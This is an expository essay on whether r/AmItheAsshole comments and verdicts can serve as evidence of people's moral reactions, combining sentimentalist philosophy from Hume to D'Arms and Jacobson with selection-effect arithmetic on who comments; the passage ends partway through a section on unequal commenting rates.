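# Online moral writing as evidence of people's moral reactions

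## Online moral text and the reactions it is meant to show

Online moral writing is text on forums, in comment threads and on social media in which people judge their own or someone else's conduct. It is plentiful and easy to collect, and much of it concerns the ordinary quarrels over in-laws, rent and wedding invitations that laboratory studies of morality tend to skip. Psychologists and computer scientists use it to study what people think is right and wrong, and developers train language models on it. Both uses can treat the writing as a proxy for moral reactions, which are harder to observe. A moral reaction is what a person feels and thinks about an act when they encounter it, before deciding whether or how to express it. Forums contain verdicts, meaning stated judgments of who is at fault, and a verdict may not match the reaction of the person who wrote it.

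### How a thread on r/AmItheAsshole works

Much of the research on such verdicts draws on r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), a forum on the discussion site Reddit where people describe a conflict and strangers say who was at fault. Gordon's *How ‘Am I the Asshole?’ became the internet’s most profound query* traces it to a dispute over an office thermostat in June 2013. By August 2026, the forum's own counters showed 2.8 million visitors and 130,000 contributions a week, according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

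A thread opens with a post that tells a story, under a title beginning with "AITA" or, if the poster has not yet acted, "WIBTA" (would I be the asshole). Under the rules, the post should describe a non-violent conflict and give both sides, but only the poster's account appears in it. Posters may use throwaway accounts. Some stories are fake, "probably more than we'd all hope for", as the moderators told Gordon. They remove a story only when they think it is fake beyond reasonable doubt. Fake stories weaken claims about which conflicts people actually have more than they weaken the study of reactions, because a reader can be sincerely angry at a person who does not exist.

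Readers then reply, and the forum asks them to include a label.

| Label | Stands for | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| YTA | You're the Asshole | the author of the post |
| NTA | Not the Asshole | the other party |
| ESH | Everyone Sucks Here | both |
| NAH | No Assholes Here | nobody |
| INFO | Not Enough Info | undecided |

Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) report in *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* that the community guide adds two variants, YWBTA and YWNBTA, for acts the post's author has not yet done. Researchers commonly reduce the labels to two classes, author to blame (YTA, ESH) and author not to blame (NTA, NAH), and leave out INFO. This is convenient but discards the commenter's judgment of the other person in the story.

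Only top-level comments, which reply directly to the post, count toward the official verdict, and only if they carry a valid label. A comment with a misspelled label or two different labels does not count. Goglia, Vega and Gandelli (2025), in *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations*, collected 6,366 threads with about 6.4 million comments and found that roughly half the comments contained no judgment. A label also does not always express the commenter's own view, as *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) points out, so anyone extracting verdicts by software needs rules for which labels to accept.

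Eighteen hours after a post goes up, a bot adds the official verdict as a tag, which Reddit calls a flair. Published accounts disagree on how the bot chooses the verdict. According to Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas* (2022), it uses the label in the highest-scoring comment. *The blame game* (2023) gives the same rule, as does WHYY's *What's fueling the rise of AITA*, which is based on an interview with the forum's founder. Goglia and colleagues instead write that the bot adds up the upvotes of all comments bearing each label. The two rules can produce opposite verdicts. If the top comment is labeled NTA and has 900 votes, while three others are labeled YTA and have 400 each, the top-comment rule yields NTA and the summing rule yields YTA by 1,200 to 900. The top-comment rule has the better support, but a researcher who relies on flairs should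 check the forum's FAQ for the months the collection covers. Under either rule, the flair reflects votes, not the number of people who wrote each verdict.

*amitheasshole flairs* tabulates bot records from November 2022 to April 2023, in which 72 per cent of posts received the label NTA and 16 per cent received YTA. The top comment in these records was posted an average of 14.5 minutes into the thread, and its author earned a point toward a rank displayed beside their username.

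Most users either tell stories or judge them, but not both. Of the 2.44 million users Hou and colleagues counted between 2014 and 2022, 1.72 million only commented, about half a million only posted, and fewer than one in ten did both.

### Why feelings, and why this text

Sentimentalism is a family of views on which moral judgments, or moral facts themselves, depend on human feelings such as resentment, guilt and approval. The view about judgments is psychological. On this view, a judgment that an act is wrong consists in a feeling toward the act or grows out of one. On the view about facts, which goes further, an act is wrong because certain people would, in certain conditions, resent it or feel guilty for having done it. David Hume's eighteenth-century version ties virtue to the approval of a spectator. A view about moral facts supplies a sentimentalist standard, a test of right and wrong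 that refers to the feelings of specified people under specified conditions. Applying the test requires finding out what those people feel or would feel.

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. Developers gather a very large collection of text, much of it from the public web, and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's numerical parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and repeats this across the collection. The penalty at each step is −log *q*, where *q* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If 70 of every 100 comments under a certain kind of story open with NTA and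 30 with YTA, the best probability for the model to give NTA is 0.7. Later stages of training change how a model answers questions, but pretraining pulls it toward the proportions of what people wrote, which leave out the reactions of readers who wrote nothing.

A sentimentalist standard requires people's reactions. Forums hold millions of written judgments, and a pretrained model has already learned some of the patterns in them. If the writing could replace the reactions, it would save a lot of effort.

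Online moral text gives researchers a reasonable alternative to relying on surveys alone. Nguyen and colleagues argue that people shape their moral judgments to what they think their audience believes, even when that audience is an experimenter, so a survey or laboratory study may not bring out the full range of someone's reasoning. People write forum posts whether or not a researcher is looking. Theposts also describe familiar dilemmas, told by a person involved, rather than laboratory scenarios such as the runaway trolley. But if people adjust their judgments to their audience, commenters may also adjust theirs to other forum users, who on AITA can vote on what they write.

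### From the event to the corpus

Several steps separate a reaction from a line in a dataset. Someone lives through a case or reads about it, reacts, and decides whether to write anything. Most do not. The forum's counters for August 2026 show about one contribution for every 21 visitors. Those who write choose their own words, which may not include a usable label. Other readers then vote the comment up or down, and the site ranks it. Finally, whoever assembles the dataset keeps the comment or drops it.

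Researchers can drop a large share of the text they collect. Nguyen and colleagues kept 108,307 of 148,691 posts after requiring, among other things, at least 50 words and 10 comments. Hou and colleagues analysed 126,716 of almost 37 million top-level comments, about one in 290, because they needed commenters and authors whose age and gender they could establish. Chen and colleagues chose 135 of 102,998 posts, leaving out topics such as death, race and sex and favouring threads that had divided the forum's users. Each choice suits the researchers' question, but none of the three collections is a representative sample of how people react.

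The whole chain fits in one line of arithmetic. Let *N* be the number of times people meet a given case. Let *p*(*v*) be the share of them who reach verdict *v*, *w*(*v*) the share of those who go on to write it in a recognisable form, and *k*(*v*) the share of such texts that the collection keeps. Then:

recorded texts with verdict *v* = *N* × *p*(*v*) × *w*(*v*) × *k*(*v*)

Only *p*(*v*) describes how people reacted. The other three factors describe how often the case comes up, who speaks, and what remains in the collection. Votes and ranking affect *k* whenever a collection keeps only the top comments or the official flair.

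Dividing the counts for two verdicts, *a* and *b*, on the same case shows which of these factors can mislead:

recorded ratio of *a* to *b* = [*p*(*a*) ÷ *p*(*b*)] × [*w*(*a*) ÷ *w*(*b*)] × [*k*(*a*) ÷ *k*(*b*)]

Because *N* cancels within a single case, the number of people who came across the case does not matter. Most of them kept quiet, but this causes error only if one camp kept quiet at a higher rate than the other. *N* does not cancel across cases. All else equal, a kind of quarrel that turns up ten times as often fills ten times as much of the corpus, so any average over the corpus is weighted toward it.

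Suppose a thousand people read a post, and 600 of them do not blame the author while 400 do. Then *N* is 1,000, and *p* is 0.6 for "not to blame" and 0.4 for "to blame". The difficulty is that nobody can observe these figures for a real post. The split is plausible, since Chen and colleagues found that 59 per cent of the more than seven million labels left on the forum up to April 2020 sided with the author and 36 per cent went against, with the rest mostly INFO. If 5 per cent of each group writes a labelled comment and the collection keeps them all, it will hold 30 comments that clear the author and 20 that do not. The share is still 60 per cent, so the collection correctly reflects all 1,000 readers even though 950 of them did not leave a labelled comment. A collection that stored only the flair would hold a single label for this post, and it could hold the same label for a post whose readers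 split 950 to 50.

The product rests on two simplifications. First, it assumes that people write the verdict they reached. If a reader privately blames the author but types NTA, the comment is counted under the wrong verdict, and none of the four factors corrects for this. Second, it treats the factors as separate, although commenters can read one another before they decide. Chen and colleagues tested a mild form of this influence. They gave 2,159 paid participants dilemmas from the forum, asked for a verdict and a confidence rating, showed some of them how the forum had divided, without any arguments, and asked again. Among those who saw the division, 15.9 per cent of judgments weakened, meaning that the participant switched verdict or lost confidence, compared with 5.3 per cent in a control group that saw nothing about other people's views. So even an honest comment may not report the writer's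 initial reaction to the case if they read the thread first.

### Verdict, feeling and public norm

"People's moral reactions" can mean more than one thing, and a text that is good evidence of them in one sense may be poor evidence in another.

The least demanding target is the verdict, meaning whom each reader would hold at fault if asked in private. In the invented example, the verdicts split 600 to 400. AITA labels come closest to this target because the forum asks for this kind of judgment, and the product formula was written with it in mind.

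A count of verdicts does not show what people feel or how strongly. Of 400 commenters who label the author YTA, 350 might be faintly annoyed and 50 furious, or the reverse. The wording of their comments may help, though it does not simply track the count. Chen and colleagues graded how certain commenters sounded. In a thread about someone who had called a friend fat after the friend called them a twig, 54 per cent of verdicts went against the author, but only 39 per cent of the comments on that side sounded certain, compared with 90 per cent on the minority side. Even a commenter who is certain that a stranger behaved badly may not be angry about it. A standard based on resentment or guilt therefore needs evidence of feeling that a count of verdicts does not provide.

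The remaining target is the public norm, which is what members of a community will state, and leave unchallenged, in front of one another. It can differ from what they privately think. One way this happens is pluralistic ignorance, which Goglia and colleagues describe as people rejecting a norm in private, wrongly assuming that others accept it, and going along with it in public. Forum text is close to direct evidence of public norms, because self-censorship and attempts to please the audience are part of what researchers studying norms want to observe. If all 400 readers who blame the author stayed silent because they expected a pile-on, the thread would badly misrepresent readers' verdicts but still accurately show what people can say on that forum.

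## Deciding which reactions the standard requires

Sentimentalists disagree about which feelings bear on right and wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Sentimentalism* uses "sentiment" broadly, to cover emotions, desires, plans and dispositions to have them. A researcher therefore has to decide which reactions the standard requires before asking whether forum text supplies them.

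A raw reaction is a moral reaction as it first arises, with whatever bias the person's position gives it. A corrected reaction is the one that person has, or would have, after allowing for that bias. Some theories instead require publicly avowed norms, the rules people will state and defend in front of others.

Suppose Ruth promises to help her friend Tom move house on Saturday. That morning someone offers her a concert ticket, so she texts Tom an apology and goes. Tom carries most of the boxes himself. Ruth posts the story on AITA, and the replies include "A promise is a promise", "I'd be furious" and "He could have hired movers". The value of these comments as evidence depends on the theory.

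### Hume's general point of view

In *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume traced moral approval to sympathy. He argued that people approve of a character trait because they share, in imagination, the pleasure it gives others. He saw the objection that if approval came from sympathy, it should vary as sympathy does. Sympathy is stronger toward friends than strangers, and toward compatriots than foreigners, yet people approve of the same qualities in China as in England.

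Hume answered that people learn to correct for their own position. If everyone judged a man only by how he affected them, they would constantly contradict one another, and each would have to change his mind whenever his own situation changed. To talk to each other at all, they adopt the shared point of view of the people who have dealings with the man. Hume's example is a diligent servant, who may stir more affection in his master than Marcus Brutus does in a history book. The master does not conclude that the servant is more admirable, because he knows that Brutus would move him more if he were equally close.

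The correction does not always change people's feelings. Hume wrote that experience teaches people a method of correcting their sentiments, "or at least, of correcting our language" where the sentiments are stubborn. When people condemn a crime in a history book as strongly as one committed nearby last week, they mean that the old crime would provoke the same disapproval if it were as close.

On this account, a calm forum verdict can still be useful, because a commenter who feels nothing about Ruth but writes that she let Tom down may be right about what they would feel if they knew Tom. They may also be wrong, so the verdict needs checking. A researcher could ask people to consider a broken promise among their own friends and a matched one among strangers, and to rate separately how angry they feel and how much the promise-breaker is to blame. If Hume is right, anger should differ between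 the two cases more than blame does.

AITA readers are mostly strangers to the poster, which removes one source of bias. Another remains, because the general point of view includes Tom as well as Ruth, and Tom has not told his side. A reader who simply sympathises with the person telling the story has not corrected for bias.

Hume also held that an act is virtuous or vicious only as a sign of a lasting trait. A thread usually describes a single episode, so readers must guess whether Ruth is generally unreliable or was unreliable only that Saturday. Hume also thought that people's considered judgments separate character from luck, even though their feelings do not. If Tom had injured his back lifting a wardrobe alone, many readers would probably be angrier with Ruth, although she would have done the same thing for the same reason. Giving some readers the story with the injury and others the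 story without it would show how much of their blame depends on luck.

Promises complicate the case because, as Hume argued in *Of the obligation of promises*, nobody has a natural motive to keep a promise apart from the sense that they ought to. He imagined two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. They don't care about each other, and neither trusts the other to return a day's help, so both lose their harvests. People invented promising to solve this kind of problem, though friends can do each other favours without it. Anyone who makes a promise and then breaks it loses the trust of others. Self-interest was therefore the first reason to keep promises, and moral feeling came later, with help from education and politicians.

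Ruth's promise falls under both practices. Some commenters may blame her for breaking her word, while others may blame her for being a poor friend and would have done so even if she had only said she would probably come by. Both groups would write YTA. To tell them apart, a researcher could show new readers the story without the promise.

### Smith's spectator and the rules people cite

Smith argues in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, first published in 1759, that approving of someone's conduct means imagining yourself in their place and finding that you can share the feelings behind it. He thinks people judge their own conduct as a fair and impartial spectator would. This spectator is also well informed, and later philosophers have proposed much longer lists of conditions for an ideal judge.

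Actual praise and blame can differ from the spectator's judgment. Smith described two tribunals, the public (the "man without") and conscience (the "man within"). People want the public's praise, but conscience judges whether they deserve it, and can overrule the public when the public has the facts wrong. Smith said that people who applaud a man for something he did not do, or for motives he did not have, are applauding another person.

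The same can happen on AITA. Suppose Ruth leaves out that Tom spent two days helping her move the year before. Readers who say she did nothing wrong are judging a story in which she owes Tom less than she really did. Their reactions may be sincere and impartial, but they are reactions to the story as told. Researchers can still use them if they treat the written story as the case, rather than what happened between Ruth and Tom.

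Smith would have seen some sense in asking strangers. He thought that people left alone exaggerate both their good deeds and their injuries, and that talking to a friend helps correct this, but talking to a stranger helps more. He worried most about cases where partial spectators are close by and impartial ones are far away. In a war, each citizen wants the approval of fellow citizens who share his hostility, and can win it by enraging the enemy. Smith thought factions were worse, because each side despises the few people who stay level-headed. By this reasoning, a thread about a house move is better evidence than one about a politician, where many readers have already taken sides.

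Smith's account of moral rules bears on the wording of comments. Someone sees an act that shocks them, and hearing others condemn it confirms and strengthens their reaction. They then form a general rule by resolving never to do such a thing. A person who watches a man murder a friend who trusted him needs no rule to be horrified. Once people share a rule, they cite it in arguments over complicated cases, and Smith thought this had misled philosophers into supposing that moral judgment starts from rules, as a court's does.

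"A promise is a promise" is a rule of this kind. The comment is evidence that people use the rule, which comes from many people's reactions to other broken promises. It is much weaker evidence that the writer reacted to what Ruth did. Smith described a man who feels little gratitude for great favours he has received, but does everything a grateful person would do because he respects the rule about gratitude. He is not a hypocrite, and a commenter can likewise condemn Ruth sincerely without feeling much.

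A researcher checking a rule against the reactions that are supposed to support it would collect responses to many separate cases before anyone had mentioned the rule. Comments that dwell on details, such as how late Ruth cancelled, are probably closer to such responses than maxims are. Early comments are also better evidence than late ones, because later commenters may react more strongly after hearing others condemn the act, and their reactions would then not be independent.

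### Wiggins, McDowell and Prinz on response-dependence

According to response-dependent theories, whether an act is wrong depends on how people respond to it. The usual comparison is with colour. To be red is, roughly, to look red to normal viewers in normal light, so a researcher can find out whether something is red by asking enough normal viewers.

John McDowell used this comparison in the 1980s to defend the reality of moral qualities. Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response-dependent?*, summarises McDowell's proposal as the view that moral qualities are "dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents". Because the responses must be merited, the parallel with colour fails. If nearly all normal viewers see a tomato as red, it is red, but nearly all readers could resent Ruth without her deserving it.

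McDowell was replying to J. L. Mackie, who had argued that objective values would be too strange to exist. In *Values vs. secondary qualities*, López de Sa (2006) argues that the reply, depending on how it is read, either vindicates realism about values without answering Mackie or answers him but puts realism in doubt. A researcher faces a related choice. If a moral quality is only a tendency to produce a response, counting responses provides much of the evidence needed to identify it. But if the response must also be merited, the count omits the most important consideration, which is whether people's responses are merited.

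David Wiggins gave a fuller account of how people work out what is merited. On his view, a moral quality and the response to it develop together. People learn to respond to something, criticise misplaced responses, and so come to see the quality more clearly. D'Arms classes Wiggins and McDowell as "sensibility" theorists, part of a wider group of philosophers who explain value by the attitudes that things merit.

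On these two philosophers' views, a researcher may learn more from the arguments in a thread than from the labels. Suppose someone points out that Tom had nobody else to ask, and a reader who had been unmoved by the story now sees that Ruth let him down. The useful evidence is the changed response and the reason for it, and a dataset that keeps only the YTA and NTA labels records neither.

Jesse Prinz's theory is closer to the colour model. In a review of *Ethical Sentimentalism*, Milona reports Prinz's view that emotions constitute moral judgments, though the judgments still aim at a kind of generality. Prinz understands a moral sentiment as a lasting disposition to feel certain emotions, such as anger at others and guilt about oneself. On his view, an act is wrong relative to people who have such a sentiment toward it, and he does not require the emotion to be merited. Measuring feelings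 cannot settle the separate question of whose community's feelings should count.

On Prinz's view, a researcher needs to know whether readers are disposed to be angry with Ruth, and whether they would feel guilty in her place. One measurement is not enough, because a tired reader may have the disposition and still feel nothing on a particular evening. "I'd be furious" is closer to the required evidence than "A promise is a promise", but it is still only a report, and how well such reports track felt anger is a separate empirical question.

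### Gibbard on accepting a norm and being in its grip

In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), Gibbard links moral judgments to feelings through norms. In his view, saying that Ruth acted wrongly is roughly saying that it makes sense for her to feel guilty and for others to resent her. Saying that a feeling makes sense expresses the speaker's acceptance of norms that permit it. The judgment is about which feelings make sense, so a commenter can judge that Ruth acted wrongly without resenting her at that moment.

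In an abstract for Utrecht University's *The Descent of Moral Sentiment* (2016), Jonathan Birch sets out Gibbard's distinction between accepting a norm and being in its grip. Accepting a norm depends on language and only humans do it, but dogs can also be in the grip of a norm, which does not depend on language. Birch suggests that being in the grip of a norm covers many ways in which norms guide behaviour below the level of conscious experience, from a bare tendency to act to much more sophisticated control.

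Gibbard's best-known illustration comes from Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which volunteers followed instructions to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks. On Gibbard's reading, many of the volunteers accepted that they should not hurt the stranger but were in the grip of a norm of cooperating with the person in charge.

Accepting a norm and being in the grip of one call for different evidence. People show which norms they accept by what they avow in discussion and keep defending when others object, and which norms grip them by what they do. If the commenter who wrote "He could have hired movers" goes on to argue, against several objections, that friends do not owe each other free labour, the thread is good evidence that he accepts this norm. If he also sulks for a week whenever a friend cancels on him, he is in the grip of a different norm, which nothing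 in the thread would reveal.

Forum text is therefore the strongest evidence under Gibbard's theory. But an avowal is evidence of accepting a norm only if the person would make it without pressure or reward. A commenter who defends a norm because the thread already favours it may drop it in the next thread. Following the same users across threads with different majorities would help separate the norms they accept from those they repeat.

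### Fitting feelings and profitable ones

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, who call their view rational sentimentalism, distinguish whether a feeling fits its object from whether it is good, useful or kind to have the feeling. People often confuse these questions. In an interview with Scarantino (2016), published as *On Emotions And Sentimental Values, With Implications For Affective Science*, D'Arms gives the example of a cutting joke at a friend's expense. A loyal friend should perhaps not be amused, but that has no bearing on whether the joke is funny. Someone who concludes that the joke is not funny because laughing at it is disloyal commits what D'Arms and Jacobson call the moralistic fallacy.

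A feeling fits its object when the object has the quality the feeling presents it as having. Fear fits what is fearsome, and shame fits what is shameful, whether or not most people feel afraid or ashamed. D'Arms describes a teenager who has become convinced that there is nothing wrong with being gay but still feels deeply ashamed, because his family and society condemn it. When he says that being gay is not shameful, he is not making a claim about how he or anyone else feels. D'Arms concludes that whether a feeling fits cannot be "settled by a survey", and counting online comments would not settle it either.

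He also describes someone who laughs at the boss's joke at a party and later realises that it was weak. The amusement can be sincere even though it pleased the boss and did not fit the joke. Outrage can work the same way. Upvotes for a commenter's anger at Ruth show only that the commenter had something to gain from being angry, not that the commenter is pretending or that Ruth is innocent.

The gain does change how much the anger tells a researcher. Suppose that without rewards 60 per cent of readers would express outrage at a real betrayal and 10 per cent at an innocent mix-up. An outraged comment from a randomly chosen reader would then favour betrayal by 6 to 1:

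evidential weight = share outraged if outrage fits ÷ share outraged if it does not = 0.6 ÷ 0.1 = 6

Now suppose rewards raise the shares to 80 and 60 per cent. The same comment then favours betrayal by only 4 to 3. If rewards had raised the first share to 80 per cent but left the second at 10, the comment would have become better evidence, at 8 to 1. Rewards weaken the evidence when they draw out anger at people who have done nothing to deserve it.

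These figures are invented, and real ones would be hard to get, because someone would first have to sort the cases into betrayals and mix-ups without relying on how outraged people were. Olson (2023), in a review of *Rational Sentimentalism*, complains that D'Arms and Jacobson don't make clear how anyone can find out what is fitting. They defend anger by pointing to a human concern with what people do and why, which people could not give up without great loss, if at all, and which shows up in many other commitments. Olson replies that hostility to outsiders might pass the same test. D'Arms and Jacobson allow that critical reflection can discredit some human tendencies, but Olson asks why it could not also discredit the desire to retaliate. Researchers can measure whether forum anger matches private anger, but they also need moral argument to show that either is fitting.

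Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, rejects the idea that fit is morally neutral. She agrees that the harm done by grieving does not make a death any less sad. But she argues that feeling accurately can depend on having a good character, so what a virtuous person would feel is relevant to which feelings fit. D'Arms and Jacobson's counterexample to this view is a brave warrior who feels no fear in a fearsome battle. If Yao is right, some people's reactions deserve more weight than others', and it is a mistake to count every reader's vote equally.

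Ruth's case also shows why one label may be too few. D'Arms and Jacobson hold that guilt can fit a personal betrayal even when the act was not wrong. As Olson recounts, their example is Agamemnon, who sacrificed his daughter Iphigenia so that the Greek fleet could succeed at Troy. They say his guilt fits even if he did what he morally ought to have done. Suppose Ruth had missed the move because she was sitting with another friend who was in danger. Readers could reasonably write NTA and still think that guilt toward Tom would fit, but the label would not record that second judgment. Olson would instead say that Ruth's act was wrong in so far as she let Tom down, but not wrong overall, and NTA would not record the partial wrong either.

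### Whether performed judgments are the wrong kind of thing

A sceptic can object to using forum text as evidence without looking at any data. Sentimentalist theories refer to feelings, but writing a comment for an audience is an act. People choose it at least partly for its effect on readers, and they can do it without having the feeling. Counting such comments therefore measures the wrong thing, and collecting more of them will not help.

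A comment can be evidence of a feeling even though, as the objection says, it is not itself a feeling. Hume wrote, "No passion of another discovers itself immediately to the mind." People see only the causes and effects of each other's feelings, and infer the feelings from those. Private surveys and bodily measures also record only the effects of feelings. The strength of the evidence depends on how closely the effect follows the feeling, and writing for an audience can make a comment follow it less closely.

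The sceptic also fails to distinguish two kinds of comment. One commenter blames Ruth without feeling angry because they have corrected for distance, as Hume describes, or because they respect the rule about promises, as Smith describes. Another also feels no anger but blames her while privately thinking she did nothing wrong, so the comment misreports their view. Sincere blame without anger is a problem under Prinz's theory, which requires the disposition to feel, but much less of one under Hume's or Gibbard's. Insincere blame is a problem under all of these theories, unless the aim is to learn what people will say in public.

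One can argue in the opposite direction that public exchange partly makes moral sentiments what they are. Forum writing would still differ from private feeling, but it would not be a distorted copy of a feeling that came first.

Smith supplies the strongest support. He imagined someone who grows up with no human contact. This person would have desires and fears but could not think about whether they were proper, just as he could not think about the beauty of his own face without a mirror. Society provides the mirror, because other people's faces and behaviour show him which of his feelings they share and which they reject. He then begins to have feelings about his feelings. Smith concluded that any judgment of one's own conduct must contain "some secret reference" to the judgment of others. On this account, Ruth's guilt includes a view of how she looks to other people.

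Later in the *Treatise*, Hume gave conversation a similar role. He thought that people in different situations keep contradicting each other, and that their "intercourse of sentiments" leads them to form a common standard. He added that their feelings do not always follow this standard, but that it is good enough for conversation. According to the publisher's description of Gibbard's book, "working out in discussion how to live, and how to feel about things" is a central human activity. Gibbard links discussion to norms especially closely, since he thinks that being ready to avow a norm in discussion is part of accepting it.

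A private survey response is free of pressure from the current audience, but still reflects the influence of audiences the person has had throughout their life. The reaction is therefore raw only in relation to the case at hand. If years of reading AITA have changed how someone feels about cancelled plans, that change is now part of their moral reaction, and a researcher should not try to subtract it.

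A thread may help form people's sentiments without recording them accurately. A commenter may make a point in an argument and later give it up. Smith's mirror also works only if other people's behaviour shows whether they share a feeling. If people fake reactions to please each other, they mislead each other about what they feel. For Smith, self-judgment may refer to what others actually think, to what they would think under some condition, or to what they ought to think. Ruth could read 300 comments clearing her and still feel guilty, because she knows what she left out. Smith compared praise won by unfair means to a court victory won by bribing the judges, which cannot assure the winner that he was in the right.

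How much weight public exchange deserves thus depends on how it changes people's judgments. In Hume's account, correction happens because people in different positions meet and contradict each other, so a forum where everyone shares a position gives them little reason to correct anything. In Wiggins's account, refinement happens because people give reasons. When Chen and colleagues showed participants how the forum had divided, the participants' judgments shifted. This is evidence that public judgment influences private judgment, but not that it corrects it, because the participants had seen no arguments and learned nothing new about the case.

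A researcher could test directly whether discussion corrects people's reactions. One group of readers would see Ruth's story with only a tally of verdicts, another would see it with the best arguments on each side, and a third would see only the story. Everyone would give a private judgment immediately and again a week later. If the arguments had a lasting effect and the tally's effect faded, the discussion would have helped to form people's reactions. If the tally had as much effect as the arguments, the forum would be spreading verdicts without improving them.

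The sceptic's objection is therefore strongest when a theory requires raw feeling, and the reply is strongest when the theory requires norms that people have discussed and are prepared to defend. Theories that require corrected reactions are an intermediate case, because a thread may contain corrections but does not show which comments are corrections.

| Theory | What it refers to | Evidence required | Most useful part of a thread |
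|---|---|---|---|
| Hume | Approval or blame from a shared point of view | Corrected reactions | Verdicts from readers with no stake who consider everyone affected |
| Smith, on judging an act | The feelings of an informed, impartial spectator | Corrected reactions | Comments by strangers on a full and fair account |
| Smith, on how rules form | Many people's responses to particular acts | Raw reactions across many cases | Early comments about details, before anyone cites a rule |
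| Wiggins and McDowell | Responses that the act merits | Corrected reactions, with reasons | Arguments and changes of mind |
| Prinz | Lasting dispositions to feel anger, guilt and similar emotions | Raw reactions, measured repeatedly | Reports of feeling, if checked against other measures |
| Gibbard, on accepting a norm | Norms for guilt and resentment | Publicly avowed norms, if sincere | Positions that users defend across threads |
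| Gibbard, on being in a norm's grip | Norms that guide behaviour without being stated | Raw reactions, as shown in behaviour | Very little |
| D'Arms and Jacobson | Feelings that fit their objects | Corrected reactions, with reasons for thinking they fit | Reasons about the act itself, not about the benefits of being angry |

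## Checking who wrote, and about which cases

A forum records reactions only from people who chose to write, and only about conflicts that somebody chose to post. This can produce a selection effect, an error that arises because the recorded people or cases differ systematically from the unrecorded ones. In a collection of AITA threads, the error can come from who comments, which conflicts people post, and what posters leave out or make up.

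### Readers and writers

In August 2019, a journalist surveyed AITA's users with the moderators' help, and more than 15,000 people responded. According to Vice's *On Reddit's 'Am I the Asshole?'*, over 68 per cent of them lived in North America and 22 per cent in Europe. More than 80 per cent were white, 77 per cent were aged 18 to 34, and only 3.4 per cent were 45 or older. Almost 70 per cent had never married, which may affect how they judge husbands and wives. Three quarters placed themselves left of centre. On a standard questionnaire about moral values, respondents gave most weight to harm and fairness and least to purity.

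Respondents made up only 1.5 per cent of the forum's users, so the survey has its own selection problem. Of the respondents, 63 per cent identified as female, but women are often more likely than men to complete surveys. If women on AITA were twice as likely as men to respond, they would be only 46 per cent of users. Differences in response rates are less likely to explain the age skew. Even if users aged 45 and over were half as likely to respond as everyone else, they would make up less than 7 per cent of the forum. Later data also suggest that the forum's users are young and mostly female. Among 105,376 users who gave a consistent age and gender in their posts, Hou and colleagues found that 69 per cent were women and that the median year of birth was 1998.

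Most visitors to AITA rarely write there. Just over half of Vice's respondents had never posted or commented, and 3.6 per cent commented frequently. The forum's counters for August 2026 imply that at most 4.6 per cent of visitors wrote anything in a given week, and the share is lower if some of them wrote more than once. Nautilus puts AITA's membership at 24 million, more than eight times the number of people who visit in a week, so membership is a poor guide to the size of the audience.

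A small group of users writes a large part of the text. Hou and colleagues looked at 177,721 users who had both posted and commented but whose age and gender they could not establish. These users had written 26 comments each on average, with a standard deviation of 165. From those two numbers one can work out how prolific the author of a randomly chosen comment is likely to be:

average output of a comment's author = mean + (standard deviation² ÷ mean) = 26.3 + (164.9² ÷ 26.3) ≈ 1,060

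The average user in this group had written 26 comments, but the average comment came from someone who had written about a thousand, because a person with 1,000 comments is 1,000 times as likely to turn up in a random draw of comments as a person with one. Hou and colleagues' data end in 2022, but a dataset described in *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) also contains many heavy users. Its 13,000 commenters, who were not a random sample, had left 3.6 million other comments on the forum, or about 280 each. Political posting on Twitter was even more concentrated, with 10 per cent of users writing 97 per cent of the political posts, according to a finding cited in *Morality in the anthropocene* (Robertson, Shariff and Van Bavel, 2024).

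Anyone using such data can calculate the verdict shares twice, first counting every comment once and then every user once. If the results differ, heavy users judge differently from the rest. Hou and colleagues instead simply excluded anyone with more than 100 comments.

### Whom commenters side with

A skewed group of commenters distorts the verdicts only if different kinds of people judge differently. Judgments do differ by gender and age, but not by much. Hou and colleagues found that commenters who shared the poster's gender were 3.2 percentage points more likely to write NTA than those who did not, after allowing for the topic, the length of the post and how readily men and women give NTA in general. The difference was 5.4 points in conflicts between a man and a woman, and there was no detectable difference when the poster and the other party had the same gender.

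Age had a smaller effect. If a 20-year-old commenter reads a post by another 20-year-old instead of a 30-year-old, the chance of an NTA verdict rises by about one percentage point on average. The effect shrank with the commenter's age and was no longer statistically significant among older commenters.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much AITA's gender balance affects its verdicts. Women wrote 81 per cent of the comments in Hou and colleagues' final sample. When a woman posts about a conflict with a man, the share of comments from her own gender is therefore 31 percentage points higher than it would be in an evenly balanced group. Each of these extra comments is 5.4 points more likely to clear her, so the share of NTA verdicts rises by 0.31 × 5.4, or about 1.7 points. That could change the result of a close thread, but it could not produce the forum's large majority of NTA verdicts.

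Posters mention gender and age more often than other traits, but other traits may matter more. A landlord and a tenant may disagree about a deposit whatever their ages. One AITA moderator told Vice that people get angry at the "assholes" because they recognise times when they were wronged themselves. If the moderator is right, a reader whose friends have let them down will be harder on Ruth than a reader who has spent years helping other people move furniture. Commenters rarely mention such experiences except to make a point, so a researcher would have to ask them directly.

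### When one side comments more often

Suppose that, as in the earlier example, 600 readers of Ruth's story do not blame her and 400 do. If 2 per cent of the first group and 6 per cent of the second post a verdict, the thread will contain 12 comments that clear her and 24 that blame her. The people who blame her would then make up 40 per cent of readers but 67 per cent of commenters, even if every commenter was sincere.

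The general formula needs two quantities. Let *p* be the share of readers who blame the poster, and let *r* be the rate at which they comment divided by the rate at which the other readers comment. Then:

recorded share who blame = *rp* ÷ (*rp* + 1 − *p*)

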